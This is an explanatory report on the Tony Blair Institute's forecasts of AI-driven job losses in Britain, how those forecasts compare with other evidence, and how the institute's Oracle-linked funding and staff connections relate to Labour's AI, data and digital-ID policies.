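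The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives even larger figures. Koopman (2026), in *'Slow-moving tsunami'*, reports that the IMF's head described AI as a "tsunami" that could affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) gives the IMF's figure for Britain as about 70 per cent of workers. This counts people in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or improve, so it can include both a judge and a payroll clerk. The IMF puts 35 per cent of British workers in exposed jobs where AI is more likely to help them, and 32 per cent in exposed jobs where it is more likely to do the work instead. The 32 per cent figure is not a forecast of redundancies, because it has no date and includes no assumption about what employers will do.

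Employers expect much smaller losses. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who on average expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years. The same cut across British private employers would remove about 175,000 jobs. That is well above the 30,000 that tailwind adds to unemployment by 2030 and close to the 180,000 in TBI's most severe case, though some of those who lost their jobs would soon find others. The executives made forecasts only for their own firms, so the survey does not cover jobs at companies that do not exist yet. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

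### AI as it stood in 2024

TBI scored tasks by what AI could do in 2024. Three of its scenarios cap the time saved at 23.8 per cent, and the breeze scenario has a lower cap. The scenarios therefore assume that firms adopt more AI over the next quarter of a century but that AI does not become more capable. Each extra ten percentage points of time saved would free the equivalent of 2.5 million people's work and, at the one-quarter rate, eliminate another 625,000 jobs.

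In January 2026 the UK government reported that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete by themselves had been doubling about every seven months in fields such as coding and cybersecurity. At that rate it grows about elevenfold in two years. The government's review also cited an October 2025 test on more than 1,300 pieces of professional work, which had taken experts an average of seven hours each. Graders rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in nearly half of cases. The tasks were self-contained and came with more precise instructions than most managers give, but models have improved since the test.

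TBI also left out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Gorsky considered it "some decades away", citing experienced forecasters who gave it a 12 per cent chance of arriving by 2043 and a 40 per cent chance by 2070. In a survey of more than 350 AI specialists, half thought there was at least an even chance by 2060. Those forecasts predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. Even taken at face value, they imply a 12 per cent chance of AGI by 2043, within three years of tailwind's unemployment peak, and its arrival would invalidate all the job estimates.

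### How fast firms adopt AI

In the tailwind scenario, 10 per cent of firms use AI effectively by the early 2030s and 90 per cent by 2050. TBI spreads redundancies over time in proportion to this rollout, so if the rollout took half as long, twice as many people would lose their jobs each year.

Official figures suggest that firms are adopting AI quickly. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April. Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026) reported that the share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16 to 32 per cent. Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 per cent of firms in their four countries used AI. Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026)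 reported that Intuit, which sells accounting software to small companies, put regular use among small British businesses at 88 per cent. Much of the difference must come from which firms the surveyors approached and what they counted as use.

None of these figures measures effective use, by which TBI means achieving the time savings. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot can count as an adopter. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. That supports TBI's view that the benefits arrive long after the software does. But about one firm in ten reported some effect, which is already the share TBI expected to be using AI effectively in the early 2030s. A firm can report some effect without achieving the full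 time savings, so TBI's timetable may still hold, though it now looks slow.

### Jobs for young workers

Employment data do not yet show large losses from AI across the economy. The UK government cited Yale research that found the mix of occupations in the United States was changing no faster than in earlier technological shifts. It also cited a Danish study that found no measurable effect on the pay or hours of people whose workplaces had adopted AI. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant impact on the American labour market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026) reported that nearly six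 in ten people in Britain agree with Amodei, though this is evidence of public anxiety rather than job losses.

The British labour market is weak. Vacancies fell to 707,000 between May and July 2026, the lowest level in more than five years, according to the University of Bath's *Britain cannot upskill its way out of the youth jobs crisis*. Job adverts have fallen further in occupations more exposed to AI. The UK government noted a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that adverts fell by 38 per cent between 2022 and 2025 in highly exposed occupations and by 21 per cent in the least exposed. But interest rates began to rise before ChatGPT appeared, and the increases hit many of the same industries, including finance and professional services. Hospitality, where AI can do little of the work, accounted for 53 per cent of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. Another study of British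 adverts found that postings in exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release but recovered after about 20 months.

The case that AI is already reducing employment is strongest for people starting their careers. The number of 16-to-24-year-olds working in British computer programming fell by 44 per cent in 2024. Goldman Sachs economists estimated that exposure to AI held back employment more than three times as much for entry-level workers as for others, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* (2026). Stanford researchers found no economy-wide displacement in the United States but a fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, as TechFinitive's *AI isn’t helping NEETs find jobs* reported. More than a million people aged 16 to 24 in Britain were out of work, education and training in early 2026. That number has risen since 2021, and experts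 also blame a weak economy and the rising cost of employing people.

TBI's method was likely to miss a fall in graduate hiring. TBI found only small differences in exposure between age groups, with the largest time savings at ages 30 to 34 and the smallest at 16 to 19. It then counted job losses as redundancies and compared them with the 450,000 that happen in an average year. But the easiest way for a firm to shrink its workforce is to stop recruiting. Graduates who aren't hired because firms have decided that AI can do entry-level work have not been made redundant, so the comparison leaves them out.

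*Entry-level hiring in the UK*, by LinkedIn and the AI and the Future of Work Unit, reports that hiring in April 2026 was 14 per cent lower than a year earlier. Entry-level hiring fell broadly in line with the rest, whereas one would expect a steeper fall if AI were mainly replacing juniors. Differences between occupations were larger. Entry-level hiring fell by 29 per cent for accountants and 27 per cent for software engineers, while sales and customer-facing roles grew. TBI had expected AI to affect administrative and sales staff first and professionals later, because professional work would need costly bespoke tools. If AI caused the fall in hiring, general-purpose models have reached professional work sooner than TBI expected.

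The consultancy Accenture surveyed British executives in February and March 2026. Forty per cent expected AI to reduce entry-level roles and 15 per cent expected it to increase them, ThePrint reported. Two years earlier, almost 40 per cent had expected an increase. Some junior jobs are also getting harder to enter. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that the junior roles most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to require skills such as leadership and strategic thinking, which people usually learn in a first job.

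### Thirteen recommendations

TBI advised the government against trying to slow AI down. It proposed twelve "no-regrets" policies, which it thought worthwhile in any of its scenarios, and a thirteenth policy for futures it had not modelled.

Four of the policies would spread the use of AI through schools and a revised curriculum, AI training assistants for less experienced workers, help for small firms, and prizes for tools that help understaffed public services. Another four concern job quality. TBI wanted better survey data on how AI affects working conditions, voluntary disclosure by employers, clearer guidance on automated decisions, and more capacity for regulators. Gorsky often supported the proposals with TBI's "AI-user survey", which was a set of workshops and interviews with 16 people.

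The remaining four proposals would help people change jobs. An "Early Awareness and Opportunity System" would estimate each worker's risk of displacement at least a year ahead, much as a credit agency scores borrowers, and suggest retraining. Adults would get free online courses and could take out a second student loan. A job-matching portal would use AI to find suitable vacancies and help with applications. TBI calculated that such matching could put 130,000 more people in work, but that figure assumes AI would shorten spells of unemployment by 10 per cent.

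TBI's thirteenth recommendation was to draw up contingency plans, with agreed trigger points, in case AI came to do an ever larger share of work. Its example was a shorter working week, which would require decisions about pay, which days people work and how to handle industries that change at different speeds.

The most ambitious proposal for displaced workers was a savings account called a LIFESPAN fund. Employees would contribute at least 1 per cent of their salary unless they opted out, and employers would match that 1 per cent. Only people who had worked for at least two years could draw on the fund after losing a job. They could take up to two-thirds of their previous year's income for up to two years. The minimum contributions are far too small to support this, because they would add up to about two weeks' pay after two years. Saving two-thirds of a year's salary would take about 33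 years, before any investment returns.

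## Who funds the institute and how far it shaped Labour's policy

Larry Ellison's personal foundation has donated or pledged at least £257 million to TBI since 2021, according to Geoghegan and Bulman's *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (2025). Ellison founded Oracle, an American company that sells databases and cloud services to governments. TBI's turnover in 2024 was $161 million, according to Amin and Geoghegan's *Tony Blair Institute's $25,000 corporate network "smells like cash for access"* (2026). At $1.30 to the pound, the £257 million is about $335 million. Spread evenly over five years, that would equal roughly two-fifths of TBI's 2024 turnover each year. The true share in any one year is uncertain because the total includes pledges. TBI says Ellison is just one of many major funders.

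Other British think tanks have far less money than TBI. Policy Exchange and the IPPR had incomes of £4.3 million in 2023–24, when TBI's turnover was above $145 million. The comparison slightly overstates TBI's advantage, since it also advises governments in at least 45 countries and spends only part of its money on policy papers. But it can recruit from McKinsey and Meta, and its top salary rose from $400,000 in 2018 to $1.26 million in 2023, though Blair takes no salary.

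Oracle has a lot at stake in British policy. It has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022, according to figures from the procurement analysts Tussell cited by Geoghegan and Bulman. Ministers also have to decide which companies may store and process NHS records, which go back to 1948 and could be worth up to £10 billion a year commercially. Awo Ablo, a senior figure at TBI, came to sit on the boards of both TBI and Oracle.

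Nobody disputes that Ellison funds TBI, but the funding doesn't prove critics' claims that donors steer TBI's conclusions or that TBI steers the government. A donor may pay for work he already agrees with, and ministers may reach the same view as a think tank without its help.

### Oracle and the institute's advice

Most of the evidence that donors steer TBI comes from its own staff. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale, two investigative newsrooms, interviewed 29 current and former employees, most of them anonymously, and obtained documents under freedom of information law. The New Statesman published their findings in September 2025. A former senior adviser told them that on technology policy "Oracle and TBI are inseparable". By 2023 the two organisations were holding joint retreats, and one TBI employee had the job of "scaling and managing" the partnership. Former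 staff said Oracle employees put meetings in their calendars to look for opportunities, and one said the work had come to feel like "tech sales and tech PR". The journalists did not suggest that anyone had broken the law.

Much of this testimony concerns TBI's work abroad. Former staff said officials in Kenya had heard so many pitches for Oracle products that they joked about "Uncle Larry". Others worried that poor countries would accept cloud services that were free at first and then find them too expensive to leave. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, one of the few to give his name, worked on Covid vaccine delivery in Africa in 2022 and 2023. He said senior colleagues dismissed his concerns about unreliable power and weak cybersecurity. Two employees recalled that sections about risks started disappearing from their draft report.

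TBI's financial documents fit the staff's account of a change in direction. The institute offered technology-related support to one in five of the countries it worked with in 2020 and more than four in five in 2022. Ellison's large donations began between those years, but so did the vaccine campaigns, which gave governments their own reasons to want better data systems.

For Britain, the most awkward document is an August 2024 paper on preparing the NHS for AI. In it, TBI saw "good reasons" to build new digital health records on an existing system run by Oracle, and called using a rival system run by Palantir "a controversial option". Palantir's NHS contract was controversial, and building on an existing system is often sensible. But TBI was comparing a company whose founder funds it with a competitor, so a reader would want somebody else to check its judgement.

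Other apparent links are weaker. In February 2025 Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that governments should unify their data for AI, and complained that NHS data was too "fragmented". Two weeks later TBI published a paper on a National Data Library that also described British data as "fragmented". But TBI had called for easier access to NHS data in May 2024, and two weeks is hardly enough time to write a report. The episode shows only that Ellison and TBI agree, which was already clear. TBI later recommended linking data held by the NHS, the Department for Work and Pensions and the tax authority, all of them Oracle clients. But Oracle has won hundreds of government contracts, so it would be hard to propose linking large public databases without including some of its clients.

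TBI replied that it and Oracle are separate and that it "does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests". It said it was proud of their joint work in some of the world's poorest countries, and that governments alone choose their suppliers. Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, said there was no conflict of interest because TBI ringfences donations. Ringfencing controls which projects a donation pays for, but it can't stop employees from anticipating what the largest donor would like to read. Oracle and Ellison's foundation did not respond to the journalists.

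The interviews are good evidence that the donations changed TBI's culture and the kind of help it offered abroad, but much weaker evidence that Ellison decides what it concludes about Britain. The journalists did not report that he or Oracle told TBI to alter a British paper, and they reported nothing that connects either of them to the estimates of savings or job losses. Blair's enthusiasm for AI appears sincere, and Ellison may have had no need to influence him. Even then, money can matter, because it lets one side of an argument employ hundreds more people than the other.

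### Staff and meetings

TBI staff began advising Labour on policy while the party was in opposition. Peter Kyle, whom Keir Starmer made technology secretary in July 2024, had been an adviser during Blair's second term. At a private meeting, Blair told Kyle that there was "no other solution to productivity, no other route to growth" than AI, according to records released under freedom of information law. He also encouraged Kyle to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research company in Oxford that Ellison funds, and stressed the importance of the National Data Library.

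Kyle acted on at least part of this. In May 2025 he emailed officials telling them to work with TBI on the library, and attached TBI's "initial scoping work". Labour had already promised a library in its 2024 manifesto, though it was then little more than an idea, so the email is evidence that TBI helped design the project but not that it proposed it. Even so, few think tanks can get a minister to send their draft to the officials responsible.

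Health policy is a similar case. In May 2024 TBI proposed a "single front door" to NHS data, which an organisation outside the NHS would host under government control. Less than two months after the election, the Department of Health asked Charlotte Refsum, TBI's director of health policy, to help design a public consultation on GP data. She then joined a government working group on data and technology for the NHS ten-year plan. The plan included both ideas, in the form of a health data research service hosted by the Wellcome research charity. Officials had sought Refsum out, however, so this apparent outside lobbying may also have been the department seeking support for something it wanted to do.

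People have moved between TBI and government in both directions. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin report in *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair* that Kirsty Innes ran TBI's digital government unit, then technology policy at Labour Together, a think tank close to Starmer's leadership, and became a special adviser in Kyle's former department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in September 2025. Laura Gilbert said in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of government* (2025) that she left Downing Street in January 2025 to run an AI programme for the Ellison Institute of Technology and TBI. She still spent one day a week advising DSIT.

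### The action plan and a central AI unit

In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 recommendations for spreading AI through the economy and public services. Tom Westgarth of TBI worked in the small DSIT team that prepared it, while TBI continued to pay his salary. He had helped write Blair and Hague's June 2023 paper on AI and had co-written TBI's May 2024 paper on the state. The Tony Blair Institute (2024) promoted the latter by promising savings of up to £200 billion over five years.

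The secondment is the strongest link between TBI and any of the government's main decisions on AI. But Matt Clifford, a technology investor, led work on the plan, and many of its themes had other supporters. It called for a twentyfold expansion of public computing power for AI research by 2030. Blair and Hague had asked for more compute in 2023, but the Conservative government was already building a national research resource, and universities and technology companies wanted a bigger one as much as TBI did. Westgarth's presence shows that TBI had a say, but not which of the 50 recommendations would have been different without him.

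TBI had less success with its plan for an "AI Mission Control" in Number 10. Labour brought the government's digital and AI teams together, as TBI had suggested, but put them in DSIT rather than under the prime minister. The idea of a central AI team was also older than TBI's paper of May 2024. Gilbert, who joined Downing Street in 2020 as its first director of data science, set up the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence under the Conservatives in late 2023. The incubator, whose engineers build tools for departments, sat in the Cabinet Office and reported to Number 10 until Labour moved it. Gilbert thought a unit with the right political backing could work from anywhere, but she doubted that DSIT, whose staff mostly work on policy, would find it easy to start delivering technology.

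### The £45 billion estimate

In May 2024, TBI and Faculty estimated that AI could save £40 billion a year, as Hughes reported in *Embracing AI could save Government £40 billion a year, experts say* (2024). TBI's July paper put the savings at £37 billion after costs. Six months later, ministers announced that digital technology could save the public sector £45 billion a year. Kyle called it a "jackpot", and Starmer used the figure in a speech summarised by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Readers may reasonably suspect that one figure came from the other, because they are so similar.

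The government's account of its calculation makes this unlikely. Its written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) attributed £36 billion of the savings to automating routine tasks, £4 billion to moving services online and £6 billion to reducing fraud. These add up to £46 billion rather than £45 billion, presumably because of rounding. Officials at the Central Digital and Data Office had studied central government, the NHS and the police, and the government scaled up their results to the whole public sector, according to a minister's note reported in Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. TBI had instead used the public-sector wage bill and GPT-4's scores for American work tasks.

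The £36 billion for automation is even closer to TBI's £37 billion, but TBI had subtracted the cost of the technology, while the government had yet to work out how much investment its savings would need. The £36 billion was also the bottom of a range that went up to £72 billion, so the resemblance depends on which figure in the range is used. The estimate first appeared alongside the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025), which the consultancy Bain & Company had delivered, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Bain is therefore another possible source of the idea. Neither the written answer nor Computer Weekly's account of the minister's note mentions TBI.

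TBI may still have made ministers more willing to believe a figure as large as £45 billion, which they used in speeches. Gilbert, who by then worked on the joint programme with TBI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". The government set no date for achieving the savings, and the Treasury left them out of its June 2025 Spending Review. Asked why, Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the Treasury, called the figure a long-term estimate, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) cited the figure as an example of unsupported hype.

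### Digital identity

Blair has wanted some form of national identity scheme for more than twenty years. His own government introduced identity cards in the 2000s, and the Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition scrapped them after taking office in 2010. Dunton reported that TBI called for a digital version in July 2024, arguing that it would improve services and save people time. Starmer announced one in September 2025, mainly as a way to stop people working illegally.

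The change of purpose suggests that TBI was not the only influence. Labour Together had published its own plan for a digital identity card that June, also emphasising illegal working, while Innes was its director of technology policy. Her career makes it hard to separate the two think tanks' influence, because she could have taken ideas from one to the other. A government under pressure over migration might equally have turned to identity cards without either of them.

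If TBI did persuade Starmer to introduce digital ID, its success depended on his staying in office, and the scheme did not last a year. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it, and one projection put its cost at £1.8 billion over three years, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). In June 2026 MPs on the science committee said it would be "irresponsible" to go ahead until the public sector relied less on a few technology suppliers, as Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* reported. On 18 July a spokesperson for Andy Burnham, who was about to replace Starmer, said Burnham would shelve the scheme and spend the time and money on priorities such as the cost of living, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026).

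Digital identity was TBI's clearest defeat. Parliament had also put off the copyright exception for AI training, a government proposal that TBI had backed.

### The institute under Burnham

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles III* (2026) reported. His public remarks on AI have been more guarded than Starmer's. In September he said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI, according to Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026). He gave a starker warning at the end of November, reported in PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026). That worry is closer to Blair and Hague's 2023 papers than to what TBI has published since.

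His ministers have stayed in contact with TBI. At Labour's conference in September 2026, TBI planned 21 events with about 14 ministers as speakers, and its policy director, Ryan Wain, celebrated having "more serving cabinet ministers than we've ever hosted". Bright reported in *Tony Blair Institute Brings Gas-Guzzling Tech Giants to Labour Conference* (2026) that OpenAI sponsored a conversation with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and held a private reception with TBI that the work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, attended. At another event, sponsored by Google DeepMind, the former Conservative minister Michael Gove suggested putting Blair in the Cabinet to oversee AI in public services.

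Companies pay to join TBI's "Global Network for Change", which offers them "networking" at party conferences and "a more active role in selected policy programmes", according to internal documents reported by Democracy for Sale on 25 September. Members include Amazon, BP, Coinbase, Microsoft and Uber. Associate membership costs $25,000 a year, and higher tiers cost more. For example, Uber's British policy director was due to discuss self-driving cars with the roads minister on a TBI panel. TBI told audiences that companies supported such events, but not that those companies were members of its network.

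Sue Hawley, who runs the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, told Amin and Geoghegan that the network "looks and smells like a cash for access scheme". A former employee said a colleague had warned them not to describe it as paying for access. TBI denied doing "anything improper or contrary to rules". It said it does not lobby for members, has a rigorous policy on independence, and covers the cost of events through sponsorship, as other organisations do.

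Five days later, Geoghegan's *Tony's minor tantrum* (2026) added one anonymous source's claim that at least one company had paid £500,000 to join. The $25,000 fee, by contrast, comes from TBI's own documents. TBI did not answer Geoghegan's questions, accused him of "a partisan anti-TBI agenda" and said it would not engage with him any further.

Those documents support the claim that companies pay TBI for opportunities to meet ministers. They don't show that any minister changed a decision as a result, and sponsored events are common at party conferences. But conversations at receptions leave few records. In July the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which advises the prime minister, had recommended that departments disclose informal meetings at party conferences, which current rules do not cover.

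Even the records of formal meetings can be unreliable. The Ministry of Justice had declared a June 2025 meeting between Blair and Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary, as official business. A month after the meeting, it quoted TBI in a press release about using AI to prevent violence in prisons. When journalists asked what Blair and Mahmood had discussed, the ministry said the meeting had been party-political and then deleted it from the public register, as Corderoy and Geoghegan reported in *Government deletes record of Tony Blair meeting after Democracy for Sale questions* (2026). The ministry said it was correcting the record, but did not say what the two had discussed.
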